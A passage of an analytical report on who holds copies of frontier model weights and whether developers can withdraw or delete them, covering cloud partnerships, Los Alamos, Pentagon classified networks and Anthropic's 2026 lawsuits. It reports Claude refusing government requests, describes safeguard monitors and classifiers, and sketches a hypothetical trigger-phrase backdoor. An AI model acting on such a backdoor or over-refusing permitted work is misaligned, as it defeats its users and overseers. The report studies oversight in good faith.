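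The study leaves serious gaps about who holds what. The staff removed confidential details and usually wrote "at least one partnership" or "one CSP partner" (cloud service provider) instead of naming the company, so a finding about one of the three deals may not apply to the other two. The companies' evidence ends in September 2024, before Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their agreement.

The British decisions give some of the details, because the CMA examined each partnership separately and named the companies. According to the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), Anthropic had made a long-term commitment to offer its models on Bedrock, where Amazon sells access to them, and had also given Amazon a non-exclusive licence to use them in Amazon's own services.

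But that licence may not entitle Amazon to a separate copy of the weights. Amazon told the CMA that its engineers would use Anthropic's models through Bedrock to improve existing applications and create new ones, which they could do with the copies AWS already runs for its customers. The published decision does not say how long the licence lasts, or whether Amazon may alter the models or move them elsewhere.

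Google's publicly known rights are narrower still. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) lists non-voting shares, loans that can convert into more non-voting shares, a computing contract and a non-exclusive agreement to distribute Claude on Vertex AI, Google Cloud's platform for models. Unlike in the Amazon case, the CMA did not list a licence to use Claude in Google's own services. Google may not have needed one, because it has its own Gemini models. But a side letter gives Google further rights, and the CMA withheld two of the three items it listed from it, so the public decision does not rule out a licence.

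Of the three investors, Microsoft has by far the broadest known right to a partner's weights. It also had the most influence over its partner. The CMA decided that Microsoft did not control OpenAI but could exert "a high degree of material influence", partly because OpenAI depended on it for computing power. The CMA found no such influence by Google over Anthropic. It was deciding whether it could review the deals as mergers and did not examine whether a developer could recall its weights.

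### Apple's models built on Gemini

Unlike the other partners, Apple is mainly a customer. Google (2026) announced in a joint statement with Apple on 12 January that Apple would build the next generation of Apple Foundation Models on Gemini and Google's cloud technology. Apple's AI features would continue to run on Apple devices and on Private Cloud Compute, its system for processing requests privately on servers. The companies did not say who would store the weights.

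Press reports suggest that Apple would have custody of model weights that Google trained. *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* relays a Bloomberg report that Apple would pay $1 billion a year for access to a Gemini model with 1.2 trillion parameters (roughly, weights), modified to run on Apple's servers. Analysts quoted in Campus Technology's *Apple and Google Strike AI Deal to Bring Gemini Models to Siri* (2026) also expected Apple to run Gemini on its own servers in its own data centres.

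Apple's right to keep the model weights may be weaker than Microsoft's right to OpenAI's models. According to the same article, the Financial Times reported that the companies had set up the deal as a cloud-computing contract rather than a licence. A cloud customer usually pays for a service and loses it when the contract ends. But a model modified for Apple's own machines doesn't fit that description well, and a contract's label does not determine every right in it. Without the contract, it is impossible to tell whether Apple may keep using the model after it stops paying.

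WinBuzzer's *How Apple Uses Google Gemini Models With Apple Intelligence Private Cloud Compute* (2026) reported that by June Apple had extended Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud servers with Nvidia chips, for features due in the autumn. Apple would still control the system. Google, which developed the original model, owns the hardware, a reversal of the usual arrangement. It could presumably switch the servers off, but if Apple alone controls the software and the encryption keys, Google might be unable to log in and delete the files.

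The new models are also Apple's own, built with Google's technology. Depending on how Apple made them, their weights may differ from those of every Gemini model that Google runs. If the versions on customers' phones also derive from Gemini, there could be many millions of copies, and removing them would require Apple to send out a software update and customers to install it.

### If the developer withdraws a model as unsafe

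Suppose that in 2028 OpenAI finds a dangerous flaw in a model it released two years earlier. It removes the model from ChatGPT and its own API and asks Microsoft to stop using it. Under the terms the companies have announced, Microsoft's licence runs for another four years, whether or not OpenAI still offers the model itself. The announcements include no exception for models that OpenAI considers unsafe. The full contract may contain one, since the CMA redacted several restrictions on the use of OpenAI's IP from its published decision.

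The only safety condition the companies have announced for the licence is "appropriate safety guardrails". They did not define the phrase, and they applied the condition only to models made after AGI. Reporters' paraphrases add little. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* says the guardrails "balance access with accountability", and TechRadar described Microsoft's rights to later models as having "some limitations and exceptions".

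The phrase could mean at least two things. It might require Microsoft to run a powerful model with safeguards against misuse, in which case Microsoft could keep the weights as long as it ran them as agreed. Or it might let OpenAI withhold a model, or limit what Microsoft does with it, until the risks are acceptable. The second reading would help OpenAI more, particularly if it had not yet delivered the weights. Neither reading clearly requires Microsoft to erase a copy it already has, and the companies have not said who decides whether guardrails are appropriate.

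Microsoft might well agree to stop anyway. It would not want to sell a product that its developer had called dangerous, and if the flaw caused harm, OpenAI's warning would be awkward evidence against it. Agreement would be harder to reach if the companies disagreed about the danger. Microsoft might think its own safeguards were good enough, or that OpenAI was using safety as an excuse to take back a valuable model. The CMA found that Microsoft had used its influence to try to align OpenAI's plans with its own commercial objectives, so OpenAI could expect some pressure to change its mind.

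Anthropic's commitment to Amazon covers future generations of its models, so Anthropic might be able to withdraw one version of Claude and keep the commitment by supplying a safer successor. Amazon's licence for its own services could still cover the withdrawn version, depending on terms that are not public. Amazon and Google also have the right to consult with and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues, which would surely include withdrawing a major model. The published decisions describe this as a right to be heard rather than a veto, though they omit some details.

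Whether Google can make Apple delete its copies depends mostly on what their contract covers. If Google can withdraw only Gemini, Apple could argue that its own models are separate products. Google could stop supplying new versions and, if the contract allows, stop running Apple's software on Google's servers, but neither step would remove a copy from Apple's data centres.

The FTC staff found that at least one partnership effectively required the developer to keep the models on its partner's cloud on a par with those it sold directly. Such a clause could stop the developer from withdrawing an unsafe model from the partner alone, even if the reason was that the partner's safeguards were weaker than its own. It should not stop the developer from withdrawing the model everywhere, because the partner would then have the same models as the developer's own customers.

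## Which governments and isolated sites hold copies?

The clearest public example of a government site with its own copy of a frontier model is Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons. In August 2025, the laboratory announced that its Venado supercomputer was running OpenAI's o3 on a classified network, which handles secret information and has no connection to the public internet (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Los Alamos researchers share the machine with researchers from the two other US nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia.

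### How OpenAI's weights reached Los Alamos

In January 2025, OpenAI said in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) that it would work with Microsoft to install "o1 or another o-series model". The o-series models reason through a problem before answering. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said the same day that it would move its Venado supercomputer to a classified network.

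OpenAI brought the weights to the laboratory in May 2025 in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security, according to Joshua Keating, who visited in January 2026 for Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. A portable drive could probably have held the files, so the briefcases were presumably for protection.

It is unclear whether o3's weights reached Venado before or after the machine moved to the classified network. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* described the move as under way on 15 May 2025. Vox dates the move to August, but at the end of that month the laboratory said only that it had happened "earlier this year". If o3 ran on Venado before the move, there could be backups to delete on unclassified storage as well as the copy on the classified machine.

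A private company, Triad National Security, runs Los Alamos, the government laboratory that holds the copy, for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. The laboratory has its own director for high-performance computing, and its staff presumably administer Venado. OpenAI said it would review how the laboratories used its models, and that its researchers with security clearances would advise on safety. Neither task requires an account that can delete files. OpenAI's engineers also cannot log in from the company's offices, because the laboratory's computers are cut off from the internet.

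One delivery of weights can become many copies inside a machine as large as Venado, which has 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips. If each chip has 96 gigabytes of fast memory, a common configuration, the total is about 246 terabytes, enough to hold more than 200 copies of the one-terabyte model from the earlier illustration. A restart would erase the copies in memory and leave only the files on disks and in backups.

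### What happens to an old model at Los Alamos?

Neither OpenAI nor the laboratory has said what happens to a model's weights when a newer one replaces it. OpenAI has released several generations of models since o3. If the laboratory has installed one of them, it might have deleted o3 as obsolete, or kept it so that researchers could repeat earlier work.

OpenAI could not simply take the disks back, because US security rules generally treat a disk as classified once someone has connected it to a classified system. The laboratory would have to erase or destroy the disks on site. If the laboratory allowed it, OpenAI could send employees with clearances to watch, but they would still rely on the laboratory to show them every disk.

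Fine-tuning would make it even harder for OpenAI to get the weights back. Vox reports that data from more than 1,000 US nuclear tests is now used to train AI that helps the laboratory assess weapons, but it does not establish whether anyone has trained OpenAI's models on that data. If someone has, the fine-tuned weights could reveal some of the data, and the laboratory would presumably classify them. OpenAI could then ask the laboratory to destroy the weights but would be unlikely to get them back.

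Supercomputers at Los Alamos now last three to five years on average, and Venado opened in April 2024, so the laboratory may replace it between 2027 and 2029. That would be a natural time to destroy its disks, although staff could copy the weights to a successor first. In July 2026, NNSA (2026) announced plans for two more Los Alamos supercomputers, Mission and Vision. According to Vox, one is for weapons research and the other for less sensitive science. If OpenAI's models run on either of them, the laboratory will hold another copy of the weights.

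### Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks

The Pentagon's copies are harder to trace, partly because it uses similar products on classified and unclassified systems. It grades cloud systems by Impact Level, and Level 5 is the highest for sensitive but unclassified data. Level 6 covers secret data, and Level 7 is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

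The department's best-known AI service, GenAI.mil, is unclassified. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and the Grok models of xAI, now part of SpaceX, joined it on 31 August 2026. All three have clearance for Level 5. A model's presence on GenAI.mil is therefore not evidence that a classified network holds a copy.

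Claude was on those networks earlier than its main rivals. In spring 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that Claude Gov, Anthropic's version for national security agencies, was still the only model deployed on classified networks. OpenAI and xAI had signed contracts, but their models were not ready. Mowshowitz was discussing the Pentagon's contracts, and his claim makes more sense if it applies only to the Pentagon's own networks. Elsewhere in the US government, Los Alamos was already running o3, and Microsoft had announced in May 2024 that it had put GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for intelligence agencies.

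The Pentagon used Claude through contractors. Breaking Defense describes it as part of Maven, the data-analysis company Palantir's toolkit for analysing intelligence and planning operations. In November 2024, Anthropic, Palantir and AWS announced that Claude would run in Palantir's Level 6 environment, which AWS hosts. AWS had the hardware, Palantir ran the environment around the model, and Pentagon staff used the model. The Pentagon could give orders to its contractors, but it was not necessarily able to delete the weights itself. The next section covers sworn evidence about what Anthropic could do to these copies.

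Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said on 10 September 2026 that the department had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work from Anthropic's models to others (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). All the Maven work had moved months earlier. These figures measure use, so they do not show whether AWS or Palantir has erased any weights.

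In May 2026, Breaking Defense noted reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), the department's electronic intelligence agency, was using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the ban. The agency might have had its own copy or used one that Anthropic or a cloud company was running.

### What OpenAI agreed with the Pentagon

OpenAI has published more about its classified work than the Pentagon's other suppliers. It announced its agreement on 28 February 2026 and added further terms on 2 March. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the department, the models run only in the cloud and not on "edge devices", meaning hardware in the field such as a drone or a vehicle. OpenAI describes this as a safeguard against autonomous weapons, which it says would need a model on the device itself. The rule also limits how many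 places hold a copy. If a model were installed on drones, an enemy could get a copy by capturing one, and nobody could delete the files from a drone that had stopped communicating.

OpenAI also runs the "safety stack", the software around the model that enforces its limits. The stack includes classifiers, smaller models that check requests and answers for forbidden uses. OpenAI says it can update the classifiers and use them to verify independently that the department respects its limits. It also says that it will not supply models without safety training, and that its engineers and researchers with clearances will take part in the work.

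Under these terms, OpenAI has more to do inside the classified system than a developer that relies on a written usage policy. To update a classifier on a network with no internet connection, OpenAI's cleared staff have to work on that network or send the update through an approved transfer process. But an engineer who can update the classifier may not have permission to access the files that hold the main model's weights. The published terms establish that OpenAI operates the safeguards, but not who has custody of the weights.

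Several cloud companies run data centres for secret and top-secret work that are separate from their ordinary commercial cloud, so "cloud" in this setting may mean a system with no connection to the internet. OpenAI did not name the company it would use. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* cited the New York Times as noting that OpenAI was not yet on the Amazon cloud that the government uses. Microsoft was the likelier host then, since it already ran OpenAI's models on Azure and had worked on the Los Alamos installation. AWS has since added OpenAI's models to Bedrock, so it may now run them on classified networks too.

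OpenAI says the agreement does not cover the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, which would need a new agreement to use its services. A copy of an OpenAI model at one of those agencies would therefore come under different terms, such as those of Microsoft's cloud for intelligence work.

OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke it, as with any contract, but does not say what would then happen to the weights. If a cloud company hosts them, OpenAI would presumably ask that company to delete them. The company would then have to choose between OpenAI, its supplier, and the Pentagon, one of its largest customers, which might tell it to keep the model running for an operation in progress.

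### Who has the other suppliers' copies?

On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon announced that eight companies would deploy their technology on Level 6 and Level 7 networks. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle. The announcement does not name any models, identify who would host them or give any dates. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were still finalising their contracts.

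The eight companies have different roles, so the list doesn't reliably show which weights each one holds. AWS, Microsoft and Oracle are on it mainly as infrastructure providers, and any of them could be storing another company's weights. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google develop leading closed models. Google also has its own cloud, so it could be both developer and host.

Michael described the use of open models as new for the department. Nvidia publishes the weights of many of its models, and the department or a contractor can download and run them without Nvidia's help. Reflection, a startup Nvidia backs, had not publicly released a model by July, as Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Once the department has a copy of published weights, no supplier can realistically recall it. This may be part of the attraction after the department's dispute with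 Anthropic, although Michael said he wanted a diversity of suppliers.

Michael told reporters that Maven users had newer versions of ChatGPT, and also Grok, by September. His remarks are the best public evidence that OpenAI's and xAI's models are running in classified work. He did not mention Gemini in that context, so the evidence for Google is weaker. Vincent adds that suppliers and deployment methods vary by system. ChatGPT in Maven may therefore run on a different company's machines than ChatGPT elsewhere in the department.

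The table gives the likeliest custodian for each deployment on US classified networks.

| Deployment | Evidence that it has run | Likely custody | Main unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 on Venado | The laboratory confirmed it in August 2025 | Los Alamos, which Triad manages for NNSA | Whether staff delete replaced models |
| Claude in Palantir's Maven | In use before the 2026 ban | AWS and Palantir | Whether copies remain |
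| OpenAI's models at the Pentagon | Maven users had ChatGPT by September 2026 | Probably a cloud company | Which company, and whether OpenAI can delete the weights |
| Grok at the Pentagon | Maven users had it by September 2026 | SpaceX or a contractor | Who runs the machines |
| Gemini on classified networks | Google has an agreement | Google, or the department on its own premises | Whether it is running yet |
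| Open models from Nvidia or others | Nvidia and Reflection have agreements | Possibly the department itself | Which models, and how many copies |

### What the contracts have not revealed

The contracts would answer some of these questions, but few of the contracts are public. In a letter of 6 July, Warren (2026) told Hegseth that the department had given Congress almost no details beyond permission for "lawful operational use". Warren asked for the full text of all eight agreements and whether their terms were identical. OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every AI company, but without knowing whether the agreements match, outsiders cannot assume that Google or SpaceX also deploys only in the cloud or runs its own safeguards.

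The type of agreement used adds to the secrecy. Poulson, writing about an OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command, explains that the Pentagon buys much of its AI through "other transaction agreements", which fall outside the ordinary federal purchasing rules. The government does not have to list these agreements in its public spending database. Anthropic and OpenAI both received their first large Pentagon awards through them.

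*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages that The Intercept obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. They concern agreements that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million, to build prototypes for the military. The government blacked out much of the text. Only one of the contracts, OpenAI's, reflects a deployment on classified networks. As of September, The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent documents from the other three companies' deals.

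Even the documents already released may not be final. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a version of OpenAI's contract that called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then told The Intercept hours later to disregard the confirmation. OpenAI says that the document was an early draft, that it rejected the language, and that the signed contract does not contain it. The Intercept had asked for final contracts only, and nobody had marked the document as a draft.

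The dispute concerns which model the government holds as well as how that model may behave. A model with few refusals would probably have different weights from the public version, so a duty to delete the public model might not cover it, or a fine-tuned copy. OpenAI's denial makes it less likely that the government holds a different version, but outsiders cannot compare the files.

### Air-gapped copies that anyone can buy

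Governments and companies can buy a frontier model for an isolated network as a product from Google, without a special agreement. Google Distributed Cloud is a set of servers and software that a customer installs in its own building, and the air-gapped version works without any connection to Google. Google made Gemini generally available on it in 2025 and named several Singapore government agencies among its customers.

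In this arrangement, the customer has physical control of the machines and the weights on them. The contract determines who has administrative control, and the operator may be Google, a partner company or the customer. If Google's staff operate the system on site, they may be able to delete the model, but the customer controls their access to the site. If the customer operates it, Google has to rely on the customer to delete the model and to report the deletion. Encryption may limit what a customer can do with the files, as a later section explains.

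Mistral, a French developer, publishes some weights for anyone to download and sells licences to run others on a customer's own hardware. France's armed forces ministry has an agreement to use Mistral's models on infrastructure under French control. Cohere, a Canadian developer, also installs its models in customers' data centres, including air-gapped ones, and advertises that it cannot see the customer's data there. Banks and other companies with confidential records buy such products for much the same reason as armed forces do.

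A developer can't monitor these copies the way it can monitor a cloud partner's. It gets no usage records unless the customer sends them, so it may not know whether the model is still running or whether someone has made another copy. The customer also decides when to install updates, which typically arrive on physical media or through a tightly controlled transfer. An old version can therefore stay in use long after the developer has withdrawn it everywhere else, even if the customer is honest.

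Neither Google nor its competitors publish a full list of these installations. Intelligence agencies and weapons makers are among the most likely buyers and have the most reason to keep their purchases secret. The number of known customers is therefore a minimum, and no outsider can estimate how many more there are.

### Do government testers receive the weights?

The British and American governments also test frontier models, often before release, through the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their known arrangements with developers of closed models give them access to the models, which does not require the developers to hand over the weights. In August 2024, CAISI's predecessor announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for "access to major new models" before and after release.

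This access can go much deeper than an ordinary customer's. In September 2025, Anthropic described giving the two institutes several versions of its systems to attack, including some without safeguards. OpenAI described similar work, switching off particular protections so that testers could examine the others. A developer can provide this access while the model runs on machines it controls, and can end it by closing an account. The institutes would then hold no copy of the model to delete, only their test results.

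Open models are different because anyone with the hardware can download the published weights and run them. CAISI did this in 2025 when it evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek on servers it controlled.

Classified testing is the hardest case to judge. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that NNSA had been testing Claude in a top-secret environment to see whether it would reveal dangerous nuclear information. A model can run in such an environment only if a copy of its weights is inside. That copy may have been on a cloud company's classified servers, with NNSA's testers able only to log in and use the model. Anthropic did not say who stored the copy or whether anyone erased it after the tests.

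## What happened when the Pentagon ordered Claude removed?

On 27 February 2026, President Donald Trump ordered every US federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and agencies like it. Anthropic sued. The Pentagon's classified copies of Claude ran on AWS hardware in an environment that Palantir operated, so the lawsuits produced sworn evidence about what a developer can do to copies held by other organisations. Much of that evidence appears in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August.

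### Two limits on how the Pentagon could use Claude

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had used Claude Gov through Anthropic's partners since March 2025. Those partners accepted a usage policy that was looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system identifies and attacks targets by itself.

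In autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably. He also offered repeatedly to help take Claude out of use in the department's systems if the Pentagon wanted a different supplier.

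Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label the company a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from defence work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act (covered in a later section) to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The court thought these threats contradicted each other, because invoking the Act implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, while the label implied that it was a danger.

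It is also unclear how much the Pentagon needed to compel Anthropic to do, because it already had working copies of the model. The court found that the usage policy for defence work was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means or directly see how the Pentagon used the model. An official who ignored the policy would have put the Pentagon or its contractor in breach of an agreement, but Anthropic could not have stopped the model from running. Compulsion would therefore have mattered mainly for future models and for any refusals that Anthropic had trained into the weights.

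Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump ordered the government to stop using Claude, and Hegseth issued his own order a little over an hour later. Hegseth directed the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, but also announced that Anthropic would continue to provide its services for up to six months. Trump warned of "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was not helpful during that time.

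Hegseth also barred every company that does business with the US military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all Pentagon suppliers, so following this literally would have required them to stop selling Claude to their ordinary customers too. The government later conceded that no statute authorised this part of the order.

### What the removal order covered

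On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer sent the department's leaders a memorandum ordering them to remove Anthropic's products "from all DoW [Department of War] systems and networks" within 180 days. They also had to take the products off the lists and online markets the department uses to buy technology. The ban also covered defence contractors, and officials were to write it into current and future contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) dates the memorandum to 6 March and adds that removal was to happen "as soon as practical". The 180 days ended on 1 or 2 September, depending on the memorandum's date.

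Read literally, an order to remove a product from a system includes deleting its files from the disks, but an administrator could also reasonably report Claude removed once nobody could use it. The district court's description of the memorandum does not mention erasure, backups or a certificate of destruction (a holder's signed statement that it has erased its copies).

Civilian agencies acted faster, and the court's account shows that officials treated the task as cutting off users' access. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude immediately. Leaders at the Department of Homeland Security asked for firewall blocks, and the Securities and Exchange Commission told staff to make sure Claude was no longer "visible or accessible". The General Services Administration, which buys technology for much of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI service. Most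 of the agencies probably reached Claude over a network, so they had no weights to delete and only needed to cut off access.

The National Nuclear Security Administration may be an exception, because it had tested Claude in a top-secret environment by 2024. It told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models and sent Anthropic stop-work orders. A stop-work order would end such tests, but someone would still have to delete any copy left in that environment.

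Some contractors had built products around Claude, and others had used it to help make products that did not contain it. Trade associations told the court that their members had no clear guidance on how to handle "Anthropic-assisted work product" in what they sold to the government. Deleting Claude's weights would not change a program that Claude had partly written, so the Pentagon would have to decide separately whether it also objected to the program.

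### What Anthropic could do to a deployed copy

The government's case for the designation rested on a four-page memorandum that Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote on 2 March. Michael warned that Anthropic could switch Claude off or change how it behaved during a military operation if Anthropic thought the Pentagon had crossed the company's limits. He also described a risk of "drift", in which Claude would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and called Claude "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

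If Michael had been right, Anthropic could have enforced a withdrawal by shutting off deployed copies of Claude remotely. Anthropic denied having this ability in sworn declarations from its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, and its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy. Ramasamy swore that the company has no back door into the deployed models and no remote shut-off. The government did not dispute the declarations' account of how Claude reaches a Pentagon system and what happens to it there.

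Anthropic trains the model and provides it to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor, the company that holds the main contract. Cloud companies and the Pentagon then test it for security, give it prompts that imitate real work, and compare its behaviour with earlier baselines and with people's answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, though it responds to feedback. If the model passes, the Pentagon approves it for use. From then on, Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model or see the prompts Pentagon staff enter.

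The court also found that a deployed model is static and can't get worse by itself, which contradicts the claim about drift. Anthropic can't patch the model the way a software company patches an ordinary program. It has to train a new model to replace the old one, and the Pentagon tests the replacement and decides when to install it.

Claude Gov includes a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, but it gives Anthropic no control. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot block a request or change an answer. OpenAI, by contrast, says it runs the safeguards in its own Pentagon deployment.

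The findings do not cover deletion separately, but Anthropic's engineers cannot erase files on a system they cannot access. Anthropic therefore depends on the Pentagon, AWS or Palantir to delete these copies.

This is strong evidence, even though it came from Anthropic's own executives when it suited the company to look powerless. The declarations were sworn, and the government was well placed to contradict them because the Pentagon and its contractors had custody of the machines. Michael had also told the court that the department was auditing its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, but the government did not claim that the audit had found anything wrong. However, the findings apply only to models deployed on national security systems. Anthropic can still shut down copies it runs itself, such as those behind Claude Platform on AWS.

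### How the government changed its argument

By the summer, the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model during an operation. The district court treated this as a concession that the risk was "entirely unfounded". The government also accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque.

The government argued instead that Anthropic might hide a harmful change in a future model before delivering it. This worry is more plausible, because tests only sample a model's behaviour and can miss a response that depends on an unusual input. A developer could in theory train a model to stop following instructions when its input contained a certain phrase, and this would work even if the developer had no connection to the machine running the model. But the government had no evidence that Anthropic had done or planned this,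 and it did not explain why the Pentagon's own tests would miss it. The court added that the Pentagon could decline to install a new model.

The government's remaining argument was that it could no longer trust Anthropic after the company's public criticism and its questions about how the Pentagon used Claude. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government, defended a version of this concern in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), arguing that the court gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". That is a reasonable objection to relying on Anthropic for future models, but Anthropic's reserved control over the copies already installed existed only in a contract.

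### Why two courts reached different results

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that the case in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, concerned a different legal power from the one at issue in California.

| | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
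|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who might create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Early ruling | 26 March: blocked the government's orders | 8 April: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the Pentagon, with one dissent |
| Next step | As of August, the government's appeal of the March ruling was waiting for the D.C. Circuit | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October |

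The district court held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public statements, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond before punishing it. It also decided that Anthropic did not fit the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. In the court's view, Congress was concerned with covert sabotage, not with suppliers that openly insist on their contract terms. The court did not question the Pentagon's freedom to choose another supplier.

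The appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, ruled for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a national security risk. The statute in this case covers, among other things, a risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product's design or operation, which is broader than the language the California court applied. The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It found that the Pentagon had given the company prompt notice and a fair opportunity to respond, and had excluded it for refusing a contract term rather than for its views on regulating AI.

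Katsas gave three main reasons for finding a risk. First, Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that prevent it from doing certain tasks. Second, those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Third, a recent dispute over whether the usage policy allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform as needed.

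None of these reasons depends on Anthropic being able to access a deployed copy. The restrictions are already in the model when Anthropic delivers it, and the dispute over the operation was about a contract. The two rulings conflict on the law and on how far the Pentagon had to trust its supplier, but the majority's stated reasons are compatible with the finding that Anthropic cannot shut Claude down.

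In one of the incidents behind the case, Claude refused some requests in 2025 from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. According to the district court, Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to solve the problem. Refusals trained into a model can therefore frustrate a customer, and Anthropic needed other companies' help to fix this one.

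The overseas operation became an issue because an Anthropic executive had asked one of the Pentagon's software suppliers about Claude's role in it. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. Michael also complained that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. The Pentagon saw this as a demand for a veto over military operations. But if officials had gone ahead without calling, Anthropic could only have complained under the contract, because it had no way to stop the model.

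Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the appeals court's decision. At the hearing in May, she called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" and saw no evidence that Anthropic had acted maliciously, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She argued in her dissent that Anthropic "did fall within" the statute's definition of a supply chain risk, according to the case summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The summary's wording is probably an error for "did not", since it would otherwise mean that she agreed with the majority on the main question.

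The full appeals court may still change the result. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings favouring the executive branch, and wrote on 20 November that it would probably rehear this one. A win would make Anthropic eligible for defence work again but would not oblige the Pentagon to use Claude.

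### Did the Pentagon remove Claude on time?

The Pentagon seems to have missed its own 180-day deadline. According to Michael, about a tenth of its classified work was still running on Anthropic's models on 10 September, just over a week after the deadline. The department expected to move the rest by October, but it is unclear whether it did.

The deadline may not have been binding by then. The memorandum of 5 March helped carry out the designation that the California court blocked on 26 March. The court's order let the Pentagon switch to other suppliers by ordinary means, but the Pentagon no longer had to keep to the original timetable. The second designation stayed in force because on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it. MeriTalk reported that month that the two rulings together left Anthropic unable to get Pentagon contracts but able to keep working with other agencies. *Anthropic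 Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the Pentagon confirmed its decision on 3 June.

While the Pentagon was removing Claude, parts of the government were starting to use a newer Anthropic model, Mythos. The district court cites news reports from around April that NASA and the Pentagon's National Security Agency had begun deploying it. The White House budget office was also preparing rules for other agencies to use it. If any of these agencies received its own copy, the government was acquiring new Anthropic weights while getting rid of old ones. Even if the Pentagon said it had finished moving its work off Claude, an Anthropic model could still be on its networks.

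Moving the work to other models also does not erase Claude's weights. The Pentagon could be sure that every file was gone, including those in backups and on contractors' test machines, only if AWS, Palantir and every military office with its own copy searched their systems and confirmed that none remained. It is unclear whether any of them has done this or signed a certificate of destruction.

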